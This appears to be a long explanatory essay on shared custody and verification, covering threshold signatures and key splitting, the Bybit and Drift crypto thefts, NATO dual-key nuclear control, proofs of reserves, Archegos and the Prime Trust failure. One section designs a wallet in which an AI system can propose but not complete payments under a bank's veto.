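The dealer who creates the shares knows the whole key. The FROST specification tells the dealer to delete the key afterwards, but nobody else can check this. If a company generates a key and gives its bank a share, the bank cannot tell whether the company has kept a complete copy, so the split may give no protection.

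In *distributed key generation*, every holder acts as dealer for a random line of their own and sends each of the others one point on it. Each holder then adds up the points they have:

| Whose line | Line | Dina's point | Emil's point | Faye's point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Emil | 4 + 5x | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| Faye | 1 + 14x | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Sum | 7 + 3x | 10 | 13 | 16 |

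The totals are the same three shares as before, but this time no one has seen the 7. Dina knows that her line contributes 2 but not what the others contribute. In practice, the holders also publish disguised versions of their lines so that each can check that the points they receive are genuine. The FROST specification mentions distributed generation but does not give the details.

A company that already has a crypto wallet should generate a new key together with its bank and move the assets to the new address. If it split the old key instead, any forgotten copy of that key would still work.

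### Standards in 2026

RFC 9591 is informational, not an internet standard. The US government's standards institute, NIST, published its final call for threshold schemes on 20 January 2026. Teams present previews, then submit full packages with open-source code for public analysis. By mid-October, teams had presented 60 proposals over three rounds, including FROST, but in November NIST still had not announced a deadline for the packages. Brandao and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, expect the analysis to feed into a report that may include recommendations, so a standard is probably years away.

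A bank can use FROST in the meantime, since software that checks ordinary signatures of the types FROST supports will also accept FROST signatures. But a large quantum computer would break both FROST and ordinary Schnorr signatures. Many of the proposals to NIST are threshold versions of signatures designed to resist quantum attacks.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Shamir proved that fewer than t shares reveal nothing about the secret. The proof for FROST shows that fewer than t dishonest holders cannot forge a signature, provided that the holders got their shares securely and that a well-studied mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers think. Both assumptions are good, and thieves seldom attack them.

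Two further assumptions, which no proof covers, are that the holders are independent and that they know what they are signing. If three holders work for the same boss, their willingness to join a fraud is correlated, and the formula for two colluding clerks applies to them too. FROST signers receive the message from the coordinator, and the signature they produce is valid even if that message empties the account. Connolly and colleagues recommend checks so that signers do not act as "signing oracles for arbitrary messages", but leave those checks to whoever builds the system.

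### Bybit

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed a North Korean group in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The coins were in a multi-signature wallet, and according to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, at least three people had to approve each transaction.

Bybit's signers all used a web page run by Safe, the outside company that provided the wallet. The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page. When Bybit's staff began a routine transfer from offline storage to an online wallet, the page displayed that transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. An investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* thought the signers had approved the transaction without checking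 its full details on the separate hardware device that Bybit used for signing.

Bybit (2025) stressed that outside investigators had found no breach of its own systems. That may well be right, but it is little comfort, because Bybit's signers relied on Safe's page to see what they were approving. The signers also deserve some sympathy, since signing devices often show raw code. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) tested how people read such screens and found that they misunderstood the data and had misplaced confidence in what they saw.

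Bybit had shared control of the wallet among several people without giving them independent information. If each of three signers misses a bad transaction once in 100 times, and each checks it with their own tools, all three will miss it once in a million times. If they all read the same screen, and attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over that screen, the risk is at least about 1 in 1,000, and adding ten more signers who use the same screen would not lower that minimum. Threshold signatures would not have lowered it either, since the holders of the key shares would have signed the same false message. The SEC's October 2026 proposal would require two people to authorize each transfer, and it would have the same weakness if both looked at one screen.

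A more recent theft may have had a similar cause. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) cites a preliminary statement from the exchange Binance about unauthorized withdrawals that began on 29 October 2026. Binance estimated the loss at about $6.3 billion and had found no evidence that private keys had leaked. An earlier update suggested that the attackers might have come in through an employee's laptop and a service container. This explanation could change, as the investigation was still under way.

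### Signers who only follow instructions

Under some proposals for splitting keys, the signers would need to know almost nothing. Brennan and Stolkin, lawyers at crypto investment firms, want investment advisers to be able to hold clients' assets through a group of signers whose role would be "administrative, not discretionary". Signers would follow the instructions of whoever runs the arrangement, who can be the adviser, unless they saw manifest evidence of fraud. They would be liable only for willful misconduct, collusion or gross negligence.

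A signer who second-guessed every investment would slow the adviser down and want a large fee for the risk. Brennan and Stolkin also point out that a bank acting as custodian follows the adviser's instructions too. Their arrangement protects clients from a thief who steals one key, or from a single dishonest employee. It gives much less protection from the adviser, who can instruct all the signers at once and would seldom leave manifest evidence of fraud in the instruction.

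It isn't necessary for every signer to check independently, but enough of them must. Syed and colleagues require an honest signer who checks for themselves in every group that is able to sign. If n people hold shares, t are needed and h of them check, the people who don't check must be too few to sign alone:

n − h < t

In a 3-of-5 wallet, at least three holders have to check. If only two do, the other three can sign without them.

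### Giving a bank a required share

An AI-run company could keep its crypto assets in a wallet from which the AI system can propose payments but cannot complete them. A plain 2-of-3 split between the AI, a bank and a trustee does not quite achieve this, because the AI and the trustee could pay without the bank. Shamir suggested giving important people more than one share, and that solves the problem. The company's owners can have the key split into four shares, any three of which can sign, with two going to the bank, one to the AI and one to the trustee:

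- The bank and the AI have three shares between them and make the ordinary payments.
- The bank and the trustee also have three, so the owners can still pay bills if they switch the AI off.
- The AI and the trustee have only two, so they can't pay without the bank.
- The bank alone has two, so it can't take the money.

A human outside the company could take the bank's place, but another copy of the AI could not, because it would share the first one's weaknesses. If the company keeps its money in an ordinary bank account, it doesn't need this cryptography, because the bank can refuse payments above an agreed limit.

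The bank's signing software can also enforce limits. It would use the exact data it is about to sign, not the AI's description, to work out what a proposed transaction does, and reject anything it cannot interpret. It would also reject any change to the wallet's rules, the kind of change Bybit's signers unknowingly approved. Changing those rules or raising the limit should require a separate procedure.

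The limit has to apply to the day's total, not to each payment separately. If U is the amount already committed today, x the new payment and B the day's limit, the software signs only if

U + x ≤ B

Syed and colleagues have the system check the spending limit and record the payment in one indivisible step, before anyone signs. This prevents simultaneous requests from exceeding the limit together. If the limit is 100, 70 is already spent, and the software checks two requests for 25 before recording either, each appears to bring the total to 95. The company then pays both, bringing total spending to 120. The system keeps the amount on record even if the payment seems to have failed, because somebody may still submit the signed transaction later.

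In their tests, 64 simultaneous requests never exceeded a budget of 100 units in 20 trials, and the program rejected all 1,200 invalid requests they made up. When they deliberately corrupted the source that confirms customers' wishes, false payments went through, but only up to the budget. The program ran on synthetic records with no real blockchain or split keys, so the tests support the design's logic but provide little evidence of how it would withstand a real attack. The period of the limit also matters, because a limit of 100 units an hour allows a loss of 2,400 a day.

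At an exchange, the signer can compare each withdrawal with the customer's own instruction. When an AI-run company pays its suppliers, there is often no outside instruction to compare with, because the AI decides what to buy. If the bank asks the AI why it wants to pay a supplier 30,000 and accepts the answer, then, like Bybit's signers, it is relying on information it hasn't checked independently. To check the answer, the bank would need, for example, a list of approved suppliers from the owners or an invoice directly from the supplier. Collecting these takes work, so a bank would probably do it only for large payments. For small ones, the limit is the main protection.

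### Habit, lost shares and delay

A human key holder may also stop checking payments carefully if she has too many to approve. Suppose an AI system sends her 200 a day, and one in 10,000 is bad. At 30 seconds each, she spends 100 minutes a day reviewing them and sees a bad one about every 50 days. She will almost certainly stop reading them. It is better to let software approve the small payments under a daily limit and show her only the three or four that are large or unusual. The owners can also occasionally include a test payment that she ought to refuse, and count how many of these she approves. They need to make sure the tests can't move any money.

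Approvals given in advance are especially risky. The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026) reports an analysis of the April 2026 theft from Drift, a crypto trading platform. North Korean proxies had met Drift's staff in person over several months. The attacker then got members of the council that controlled the platform to sign transactions in advance, using a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid until somebody submits it. Days before the theft, Drift had changed its rules so that any two of five signers could act, with no waiting period.

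A waiting period gives somebody time to notice a bad transaction and cancel it. It has to come before the last signature, or the blockchain program has to enforce it, because a holder usually cannot take back a signature. It also helps only if somebody checks the pending transaction with different tools from those the signers used. At Bybit, a day's delay would not have helped if the only people watching had used Safe's page. Delay is a problem when a company has to meet a margin call within the hour, so it makes most sense for changes to the wallet's rules and payments to new recipients, which can nearly always wait a day.

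Splitting a key can also make it easier to lose the asset. If each key or share has a 2% chance of being lost in a year and, separately, a 2% chance of being stolen, and these events are independent, the risks are:

| Arrangement | Owner can no longer sign | Thief can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 2% | 2% |
| 2 of 2 | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Requiring both of two shares nearly doubles the risk of losing access to the asset, while adding a spare share reduces the risks of both loss and theft. Shamir therefore recommended n = 2t − 1, where n is the number of shares and t is the number required, which gives 2 of 3 or 3 of 5. But if a holder's consent is always required, nobody else can hold a spare for them. If the bank in the four-share arrangement loses its two shares, the AI and the trustee can never sign again, even together, so the bank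 must keep its own backups in separate places.

The bank could also hold up the company, because it might refuse to sign during a dispute over fees or be closed for the weekend. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyze a group. The owners can write response times into the contract and require the bank to help move the assets to a new wallet if they dismiss it, but enforcing those terms could take months. If they instead give the trustee enough shares to replace the bank without its help, the AI and the trustee can again pay without the bank.

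## Dual-key control of NATO nuclear weapons

From the late 1950s, the United States and several of its NATO allies shared control of nuclear weapons. The allies provided the crews and aircraft, and the United States provided the warheads. In principle, either side could block the use of a weapon, just as a bank that holds a required share of a signing key can block a payment.

These weapons separate three things: *possession* of the object, the *technical ability* to make it work, and the *authority* to decide on its use. A bomb can hang under one country's aircraft, need a code from another country's officers, and depend on a decision by both governments. A bank account usually keeps the three together. The bank has its customer's money, only the bank can send it, and its staff refuse orders from people with no right to give them.

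The United States had already argued at home about separating custody of nuclear weapons from their use. A 1946 law gave custody of atomic bombs to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, although the military would have to use them. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) quotes a general who complained in 1947 that the armed forces could be ready at all times only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". By 1959 the military had custody of the weapons at its own storage sites, but some units still did not control the warheads on their missiles. As late as January 1969, state National Guard crews manned more than half of the country's active air defense units. They could not have custody of the warheads on their Nike Hercules missiles because they did not work for the Department of Defense, so a separate detachment at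 each site controlled the plug that armed the warhead.

### The Thor missiles in Britain

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States stationed 60 Thor missiles in eastern England, each with a warhead about 100 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes the arrangement from declassified records and the testimony of Royal Air Force (RAF) officers. The British and American governments agreed in February 1958 that any launch would be "a matter for joint decision". RAF crews operated the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads.

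A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each officer got his orders through his own country's chain of command, so either government could stop a launch by withholding the order.

Planners first meant to store the warheads separately from the Thor missiles. Preparing a missile would then have taken 57 hours if its warhead was at the Lakenheath air base, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases. A missile with its warhead already fitted needed 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, which would have made Thor almost useless unless its warheads were already fitted. The decision to fit them permanently was made in May 1960.

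American warheads now sat on missiles that British crews operated, but the United States still claimed exclusive custody of them. A memo to Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, pointed out that the only real American control was one of the two firing keys. It argued that the British could claim exclusive custody by the same reasoning, because they held the other. That seems right, since two keys give each side a veto but don't settle who possesses the warhead.

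The American veto was also weaker than it looked. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that devising ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", though apparently with constructive intentions. Twigge and Scott think it perhaps not impossible that a British crew could have armed its missile without American consent, though nothing suggests that any crew considered doing so. They find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in a launch.

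The keys controlled the launch of missiles but not their preparation. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, had 59 of the 60 Thors ready to fire within 15 minutes, up from a normal minimum of 39. He apparently did not consult the American authorities, though their officers at the missile sites would have known. Washington was then treating the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign that Moscow meant to fire them. A Soviet analyst who applied the same test to the Thors would have concluded that Britain meant to fire them, and he could not have learned from the second key that Britain had no plan to attack.

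### A pistol beside the aircraft

On the European mainland, allied aircraft stood on alert with American bombs attached, and Italy and Turkey had agreed to host American Jupiter missiles. Five members of Congress's atomic energy committee, led by Chet Holifield, inspected the weapons in November and December 1960. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) wrote to President Kennedy the following February that they had visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries. It called the custody system "fictional" and warned of unauthorized use and accidental detonation.

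The committee understood US law to require American custody of the weapons until hostilities began. On an alert base, that custody could consist of one guard standing near an aircraft. Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who accompanied the committee, recalled years later how he had advised such a guard. According to Gizmodo, Agnew told the guard to "shoot at those things and don't worry about it" if he feared that somebody would misuse the bombs on a West German aircraft.

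The committee wanted the government to ask Congress to change the law if it intended to share possession with its allies. The Eisenhower administration had refused, arguing that a law on "joint possession" would limit American freedom of action. The official description of custody therefore stayed the same while practice on the bases diverged from it.

In April 1962 another group of officials toured ten sites. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program*, an observer's report on the tour, found that little had improved. At one German air base, a single American with a pistol watched each armed aircraft, next to a German guard with a machine pistol. The American could use his weapon only to defend his own life or if the Germans asked for help. German personnel decided who entered the area. The rule that nobody should be alone with a bomb had originally meant that two Americans would watch each other,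 but by 1962 a German guard was watching the American instead.

At the Jupiter sites, an American officer carried the keys that allowed the crew to prepare the missiles for firing. But the Americans could not remove the warheads on their own, because they could reach them only if the allied crew lowered the missiles. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962) calls American custody there "essentially symbolic". It also concludes that allied forces could take the armed aircraft and missiles whenever they thought it necessary, and that the United States had no effective plan to prevent this. American control was much stricter in the storage areas, which had no means of launching a warhead.

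The observer thought the Jupiter sites were well protected against intruders, but not against a revolt inside the host country or a deliberate decision by its forces to use the missiles. The latter was the main thing American custody was supposed to prevent. About two years earlier, the United States had assured the Soviet Union in a diplomatic note that its custody was "exclusive". The observer found that claim hard to justify, but Soviet officials had no way to check it.

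### Locks on the weapons

In 1960 the committee had also asked Agnew and another scientist, John Foster, to study a lock on the weapon itself. After the tour, its members recommended electronic devices to improve custody, according to a later session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right number. An attacker who takes the weapon from a guard can't get the number from him if the guard never had it.

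Kennedy's government held back new deployments to allied forces while it studied custody, then decided in spring 1962 to resume them. On 6 June Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), reproduced in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The memorandum committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those of American units. Cheaper options would have covered only the Jupiters and the allied aircraft on alert, or only the weapons assigned to allies.

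Kennedy attached an analysis by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which listed four possible purposes for a lock, in order of technical difficulty:

1. stopping one mentally disturbed person from using a weapon
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle
4. making a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it

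Wiesner thought the available locks would probably give decisive protection against a disturbed individual and would deter troops from acting without orders. He left the legal question aside. He thought a lock alone could not fully protect a seized weapon, because whoever seized it could try to bypass the lock. Only a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with would solve that problem.

Under his plan, longer-range missiles and most bombs would get an electromechanical lock. Some older bombs could not easily take one, so technicians would fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. For artillery shells and short-range missiles, custodians would keep the plugs in safes designed to destroy their contents.

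How much control a lock gives depends on who has the number. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold it, and that in an emergency headquarters could release it to the American custodian at the base. Releasing it would restore the old arrangement, in which a lone American near the aircraft was the only obstacle. Keeping the number at a distant headquarters gives better control, but the weapons are then useless if an attack cuts communications before headquarters can send it. Commanders had good reason to worry about this because NATO's communications in Europe were vulnerable. Wiesner answered that a controlled force needs a channel for the order to fire anyway, and the same channel can carry the number.

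In March 1963 the locks received the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). The Thors never got them because the RAF was already retiring the missiles and took the last off station that August.

### Nuclear sharing in 2026

The United States still keeps B61 bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to carry in a war, a practice known as *nuclear sharing*. American personnel have custody of the bombs and control the codes, while Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands provide aircraft and trained pilots. An attack would need political approval within NATO and authorization from the US president. An ally could still refuse to let its pilots fly, but the United States could use its own aircraft or missiles instead.

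Britain is due to join this mission. It retired its last air-dropped nuclear bomb in 1998 and has since relied on submarine-launched missiles. In June 2025 the government announced it would buy 12 F-35A fighters, which can carry the B61-12 bomb, unlike the F-35Bs Britain already flies. According to Libertad Digital's *El Reino Unido comprará cazas F35A, certificados para lanzar bombas nucleares* (2026), the government's Defence Investment Plan confirmed in 2026 that the aircraft would have a nuclear role.

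Buying the F-35A gives Britain only part of the technical ability to carry out nuclear missions. El Español's *Londres recupera su capacidad de ataque nuclear aéreo con los F-35A* (2026) explains that the aircraft also needs certification, technical integration and a unit assigned to the task. 45eNord.ca's *Le Royaume-Uni « n'a pas acheté » de F-35A pour un rôle nucléaire* (2026) reports that Air Vice-Marshal Jim Beck, the RAF's director of capabilities and programs, said in July 2026 that the RAF had bought the aircraft for its training squadron and that the nuclear role was a separate function. According to Aviation Week's *UK Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission*, Britain is still evaluating how many aircraft and how much aerial refueling the mission would require.

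The decision has critics in Britain. George Robertson, the main author of the government's 2025 defense review, told a parliamentary committee that the reviewers had considered the idea and were not particularly enthusiastic, according to Avaz's *Velika Britanija se naoružava*. In *The UK’s return to ‘the sub-strategic nuclear game’* (2026), Wyn Bowen, a professor at King's College London, argues for a second nuclear system under Britain's own control. American bombs on British aircraft would give Britain more nuclear options only when Washington consented to their use.

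### Does nuclear sharing break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the recognized nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly. It also forbids all other members, including Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, from receiving either.

The United States and its allies say that nuclear sharing transfers nothing in peacetime, because Americans keep both the bombs and the codes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't mention aircraft or pilot training. The United States holds that a transfer would happen only after a decision to go to war, when the treaty would no longer apply. American officials explained this view to Soviet negotiators and to the US Senate before the treaty took effect, and NATO members argue that other countries joined the treaty knowing about nuclear sharing.

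Critics, including many non-aligned countries, reply that the treaty contains no exception for war. They say that a private understanding between Washington and Moscow can't bind governments that never agreed to it. They also object that a country whose pilots train to drop nuclear bombs is preparing to receive weapons it promised not to accept. Russia long criticized NATO's arrangement, then cited it as a precedent when it announced in 2023 that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus.

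In peacetime, the argument that allies have received no control over American bombs is stronger now than it would have been in 1960, because an allied crew that took a locked bomb could not readily use it. The argument is weaker in wartime, because once an American officer releases the code and a German pilot takes off with the bomb, it is hard to say that Germany has received no control over it. Britain's case is easier because it may have nuclear weapons as a recognized nuclear power, but the ban on American transfers covers every recipient, including Britain.

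### Why a veto over money is different

A veto works only if its holder can physically stop the act. A lock gave the American with the pistol that ability, as long as he didn't have the code, but a legal claim to custody did not. Even a perfect lock shows only that nobody can use that weapon without consent. An American officer with a Thor key could not learn from it what Britain intended, or whether a British report about Britain's other forces was true.

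Money in a bank is easier to protect than a nuclear weapon in some ways. A thief who can't get the bank to pay leaves with nothing, but one who steals a bomb can work on its lock, which may only delay them. A court can order a thief to repay money, but a nuclear explosion can't be reversed. A bank's record also provides a figure to compare with a report, which a launch key does not.

Delay also does less harm when the shared keys control money rather than weapons. Thor's commanders expected to have only minutes to act, so they wanted the warheads kept on the missiles. A bank that shares a signing key seldom faces that pressure to give up its veto in advance.

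## What independent custody proves and what it cannot show

When a custodian confirms a balance, it confirms only that a named party held a given quantity of an asset in a given account at a given time. For example, a bank might confirm that it held 100 million in cash for Delta Ltd in account 4471 at the close of business on 31 December. A verifier usually wants to know several other things about Delta.

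| Question | What the custodian's record contributes | Who else could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the asset free of other claims? | Only the claims that somebody has reported to the custodian | Lenders, or a register of pledges |
| What is it worth? | The quantity, and a price if the asset trades on a market | An outside valuer |
| Are these all the debts? | Only what Delta owes the custodian itself | Lenders, suppliers, customers, courts |
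| Are these all the accounts? | Nothing about accounts elsewhere | Other banks, tax authorities |
| What were the payments for? | The payee, date and amount | The payees |
| Is the rest of the report true? | Only the parts that depend on the balance | Whoever dealt with Delta |

The gap matters most for debts. Suppose the custodian confirms assets of 100 and the reporter admits debts of 80. The reporter appears to have 20 to spare. If its true debts are 150, it is 50 short, and its creditors can recover only two-thirds of what it owes them:

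100 − 80 = 20

100 − 150 = −50

The custodian's figure is correct in both sums. The verifier could ask for a second confirmation or visit the vault, but neither would reveal the missing debts of 70.

### Proof of reserves

In a *proof of reserves*, a crypto exchange shows that it controls a certain quantity of coins, for example by moving them or by signing a message with their keys. Mt. Gox did this in 2011 by moving 420,000 bitcoin, then worth over $7 million, in one transaction. It later collapsed after losing over $450 million of its customers' assets. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) points out that a proof of reserves alone cannot show that an exchange is solvent, because solvency also depends on how much the exchange owes.

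Several exchanges introduced proofs of reserves after FTX misused its customers' deposits. PCAOB's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), a staff advisory, warns that the outside firms writing these reports probably do not examine an exchange's debts or whether it borrowed the coins. In one common type of engagement, the exchange's management chooses the procedures and decides whether to publish the results.

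### Counting what an exchange owes

According to Princeton CITP's *Provisions*, the programmer Greg Maxwell proposed a way in 2013 for customers to check an exchange's total debts themselves. It uses a *Merkle tree*, which combines many entries into one by means of a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint of data. No one can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint.

Suppose the exchange that admits debts of 80 lists four customers: Anna with 30, Boris with 20, Carl with 10 and Dina with 20. It makes an entry for each, containing the balance and a fingerprint of the balance, the customer's number and a random number. It then joins the entries in pairs:

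- Anna and Boris: 30 + 20 = 50
- Carl and Dina: 10 + 20 = 30
- Everyone: 50 + 30 = 80

Each joined entry contains the sum and a new fingerprint, calculated from that sum and the two fingerprints below it. The exchange publishes the top entry. To check her balance, Anna needs her own random number, Boris's entry without his name, and the joint entry for Carl and Dina. She recalculates the top entry and compares it with the published one. If the exchange had recorded her balance as 5 instead of 30, the two would differ. Doubling the number of customers adds one entry to what she needs, so a customer of an exchange with a million accounts needs about 20 entries.

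Anna also learns that some other customer has exactly 20, and everyone learns the exchange's total. Kraken, another exchange, cited privacy problems like these as a reason to use a trusted auditor instead.

Provisions, the protocol that Dagher and colleagues designed, hides the balances. For each customer the exchange publishes a disguised balance

C = g^b × h^r

where g and h are public values, b is the balance and r is a random number. Multiplying two disguised balances gives the disguised form of their sum:

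C₁ × C₂ = g^(b₁ + b₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

Anyone can therefore calculate the disguised total without seeing any balance, and each customer can check her own. The exchange must also prove that no balance is negative, because an invented customer with a balance of −70 would cancel a real debt of 70.

On the asset side, the exchange uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The exchange proves that it has the keys to some addresses in a large public list, without showing which ones, and then that its coins at least cover its debts. Dagher and colleagues tested the protocol with up to 500,000 addresses and 2 million customers. The largest proofs took a few hours and were under 20 gigabytes, so an exchange could produce one every day.

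### Omitted creditors

If the exchange also owes Emil 70 but leaves him out, the tree still adds up to 80 and Anna's check succeeds. Only Emil can discover the omission, and only if he looks for his balance.

If an exchange omits k customers, and each independently has a probability p of checking, the probability that at least one of them notices is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In *LPOR*, Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to an exchange that omits 100 of its 10 million customers. If one customer in 10,000 checks, the chance of detection is about 1%. It rises to 9.5% if one in 1,000 checks and to over 99% if one in 20 does. These checking rates are assumptions, not measurements. To encourage more people to check, Kim and colleagues propose a readable public list of anonymous balances, split into standard amounts, which anyone could search and add up.

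The exponent is the number of omitted customers, whatever their balances. An exchange that wants to hide 70 is therefore less likely to be caught if it omits Emil, who holds 70, than if it omits 70 people with 1 each, unless large customers are much more likely to check. Dagher and colleagues think that they probably are.

But Emil may have a reason not to check. Mohamed and Karame (2026), in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities*, describe an exchange that secretly asks a customer to accept a balance of zero in the proof in return for withdrawing his money ahead of the others. He risks little, because he can still check his balance later and present himself as a victim. They propose letting the exchange change a balance only with the customer's digital signature, so Emil would have to sign away his claim to the 70. This works well against the secret deal, but it requires customers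 to look after a signing key, and many use an exchange to avoid that.

A customer's signature also cannot reveal what is owed to non-customers, because the tree leaves out debts such as a bank loan, a tax bill or a court judgment.

### Borrowed coins

An exchange can also inflate its reserves. If it has 40 coins and borrows 60 the day before the proof, it can show reserves of 100 against admitted debts of 80. Because the lender isn't a customer, the new debt doesn't appear. The next day the exchange returns the 60 coins and has 40 left.

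*Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) notes that firms could lend each other coins for one-time proofs. Outsiders can see the coins move if the addresses are public, but Provisions hides the addresses, so Dagher and colleagues added an optional step that gives each address a fixed tag without revealing it. If two exchanges use the same coins, the same tag appears on both their lists. All the exchanges must run the proof for the same moment, since otherwise they could move the coins to a new address in between.

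The tags do not show whether a friend signed for the exchange with his own keys. Moving all the coins to one address would not prove who owns them either, because the exchange and the friend could split the key to that address.

According to Mohamed and Karame, by 2026 Binance, Kraken, OKX and Gate.io had all published a commitment to their customers' balances, a proof of the total and a proof of assets. Binance combines a Merkle tree with a zero-knowledge proof that the balances add up. A 32-core machine reportedly needs about a minute for 700 customers, so 10 million customers would take it about ten days. Exchanges have typically left long gaps, such as a month, between proofs, which gives a dishonest exchange plenty of time to arrange a loan to cover missing assets before the next one.

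Outside checking has also been unreliable. Blockworks' *Crypto ‘Proof of Reserves’ Don’t Prove Solvency* reported in 2023 that Binance's outside checker had stopped serving crypto companies, which left customers to verify the figures themselves. According to *The Treasury Proof Ledger* (2025), leading companies that hold bitcoin as an investment have refused to use proofs of reserves, which would expose their active addresses and the movement of their coins.

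Even a genuine proof soon goes out of date. Binance's customers could not have learned about the October 2026 theft from anything the company published before that month.

### Archegos: ten true records and no total

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. When it collapsed in March 2021, its banks lost about $10 billion, just over half of it at Credit Suisse, according to Hetzner (2021).

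Hwang used *total return swaps*. In these contracts, a bank pays its client any rise in a share's price, and the client pays the bank any fall, plus a fee. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so they appear in its name, not the client's. US prosecutors, cited by Financial Advisor, said that Hwang typically bought a company's shares openly until he had nearly 5%, the threshold at which he would have had to disclose his stake, and then switched to swaps. Some of his positions were equivalent to more than half of a company's shares. The SEC alleged that Archegos's total exposure grew from $10 billion to $160 billion in the year to March 2021, according to FX News Group's *SEC to amend its complaint against Archegos, Bill Hwang*.

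Archegos had swaps with at least ten banks and brokers. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals* reports that each had little or no view of Archegos's swaps with the others. Suppose ten banks each hold 5% of a company's shares for the same client, and 1% of the shares change hands on a normal day. Each bank knows that its own stake equals five days of trading. But if the client fails, the ten banks together have half the company to sell, or 50 days of trading, and the price collapses as they compete for buyers.

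A verifier with confirmations from nine of Archegos's banks would have had nine accurate records and no sign of a tenth. The banks had to ask Archegos about the rest of its portfolio, and the SEC's *Complaint* (2022) accuses Hwang and his staff of making false and misleading statements to them. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024.

Credit Suisse cannot blame everything on its partial view. Its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a committee of directors, found that the bank's staff had all the information they needed to see the danger. Archegos had repeatedly exceeded the bank's risk limits.

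Since November 2021, firms have had to report such swaps in the United States to central data repositories, according to CSFME. Regulators can use the repositories to add the positions together, but a bank deciding how much to lend probably still has to ask its client about deals elsewhere.

### Prime Trust: when the custodian fails

Archegos's banks had accurate records of their own swaps, but Prime Trust, a Nevada trust company that held cash and crypto for other businesses, lacked reliable records of what it held. According to *In re Prime Core Technologies Inc* (US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware), Prime Trust held over $3.8 billion at its peak. Its clients at various times included FTX, Binance.US and the crypto lender Celsius.

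In 2019 Prime began moving its crypto from old wallets to a new system. In January 2021 it mistakenly gave customers deposit addresses for one of the old wallets, and some sent coins there. That December a customer asked to withdraw a large amount of ether, and Prime discovered that it could not access the old wallet. It used other customers' cash to buy replacement ether.

Anyone who looked up the old wallet on the blockchain would have seen the correct balance, but Prime could not move the coins. A verifier could have discovered this by asking Prime to sign a message with the wallet's key.

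By June 2023, when Nevada's regulator asked a court to put the company into receivership, the shortage had reached customers' cash. Kharif (2023), in *Nevada seeks to impound assets of a crypto wallet firm*, gives the petition's figures:

| | Owed to clients | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $85.67 million | $2.904 million |
| Crypto | $69.5 million | $68.65 million |

A forensic accountant testified that somebody had fraudulently manipulated Prime's internal ledger, so he relied on bank statements and the blockchain instead. Prime had not regularly reconciled the ledger with its accounts. It might therefore have sent a client's auditor a false balance, even though it was independent of the client and replied directly to the auditor. Custodians also report facts, so their records need outside checks.

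In July 2025 the court ruled that Prime had "hopelessly commingled" its customers' assets. Customers therefore had to share what remained as ordinary creditors, even if Prime had originally held the assets in trust. Coinbits, a customer, argued that anyone can follow a bitcoin back through the blockchain one transfer at a time. The accountant replied that once Prime had merged many deposits, nobody could say whose coins came out, and the court accepted his view.

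The ruling left open whether a contract could have protected the customers. State laws on securities allow a custodian and its client to agree to treat cash or crypto as a "financial asset", which does not belong to the custodian. The October 2026 SEC proposal relies on a similar agreement when an adviser itself holds a client's tokens.

A trust formed in the bankruptcy is suing Strike, a payment company, to recover at least $13.9 million and 1,758 bitcoin that Prime transferred to it before failing. Blockchain Association, SIFMA and FIA's *Motion of Amici Curiae for Leave to File a Brief* (2026) argues that a ruling against Strike could create doubt about contracts covering hundreds of trillions of dollars. The trade groups represent firms that depend on these contracts, but their concern is reasonable. If the trust wins, even a customer who withdrew before the failure may have to return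 the money.

### Who pays the custodian, and how many there should be

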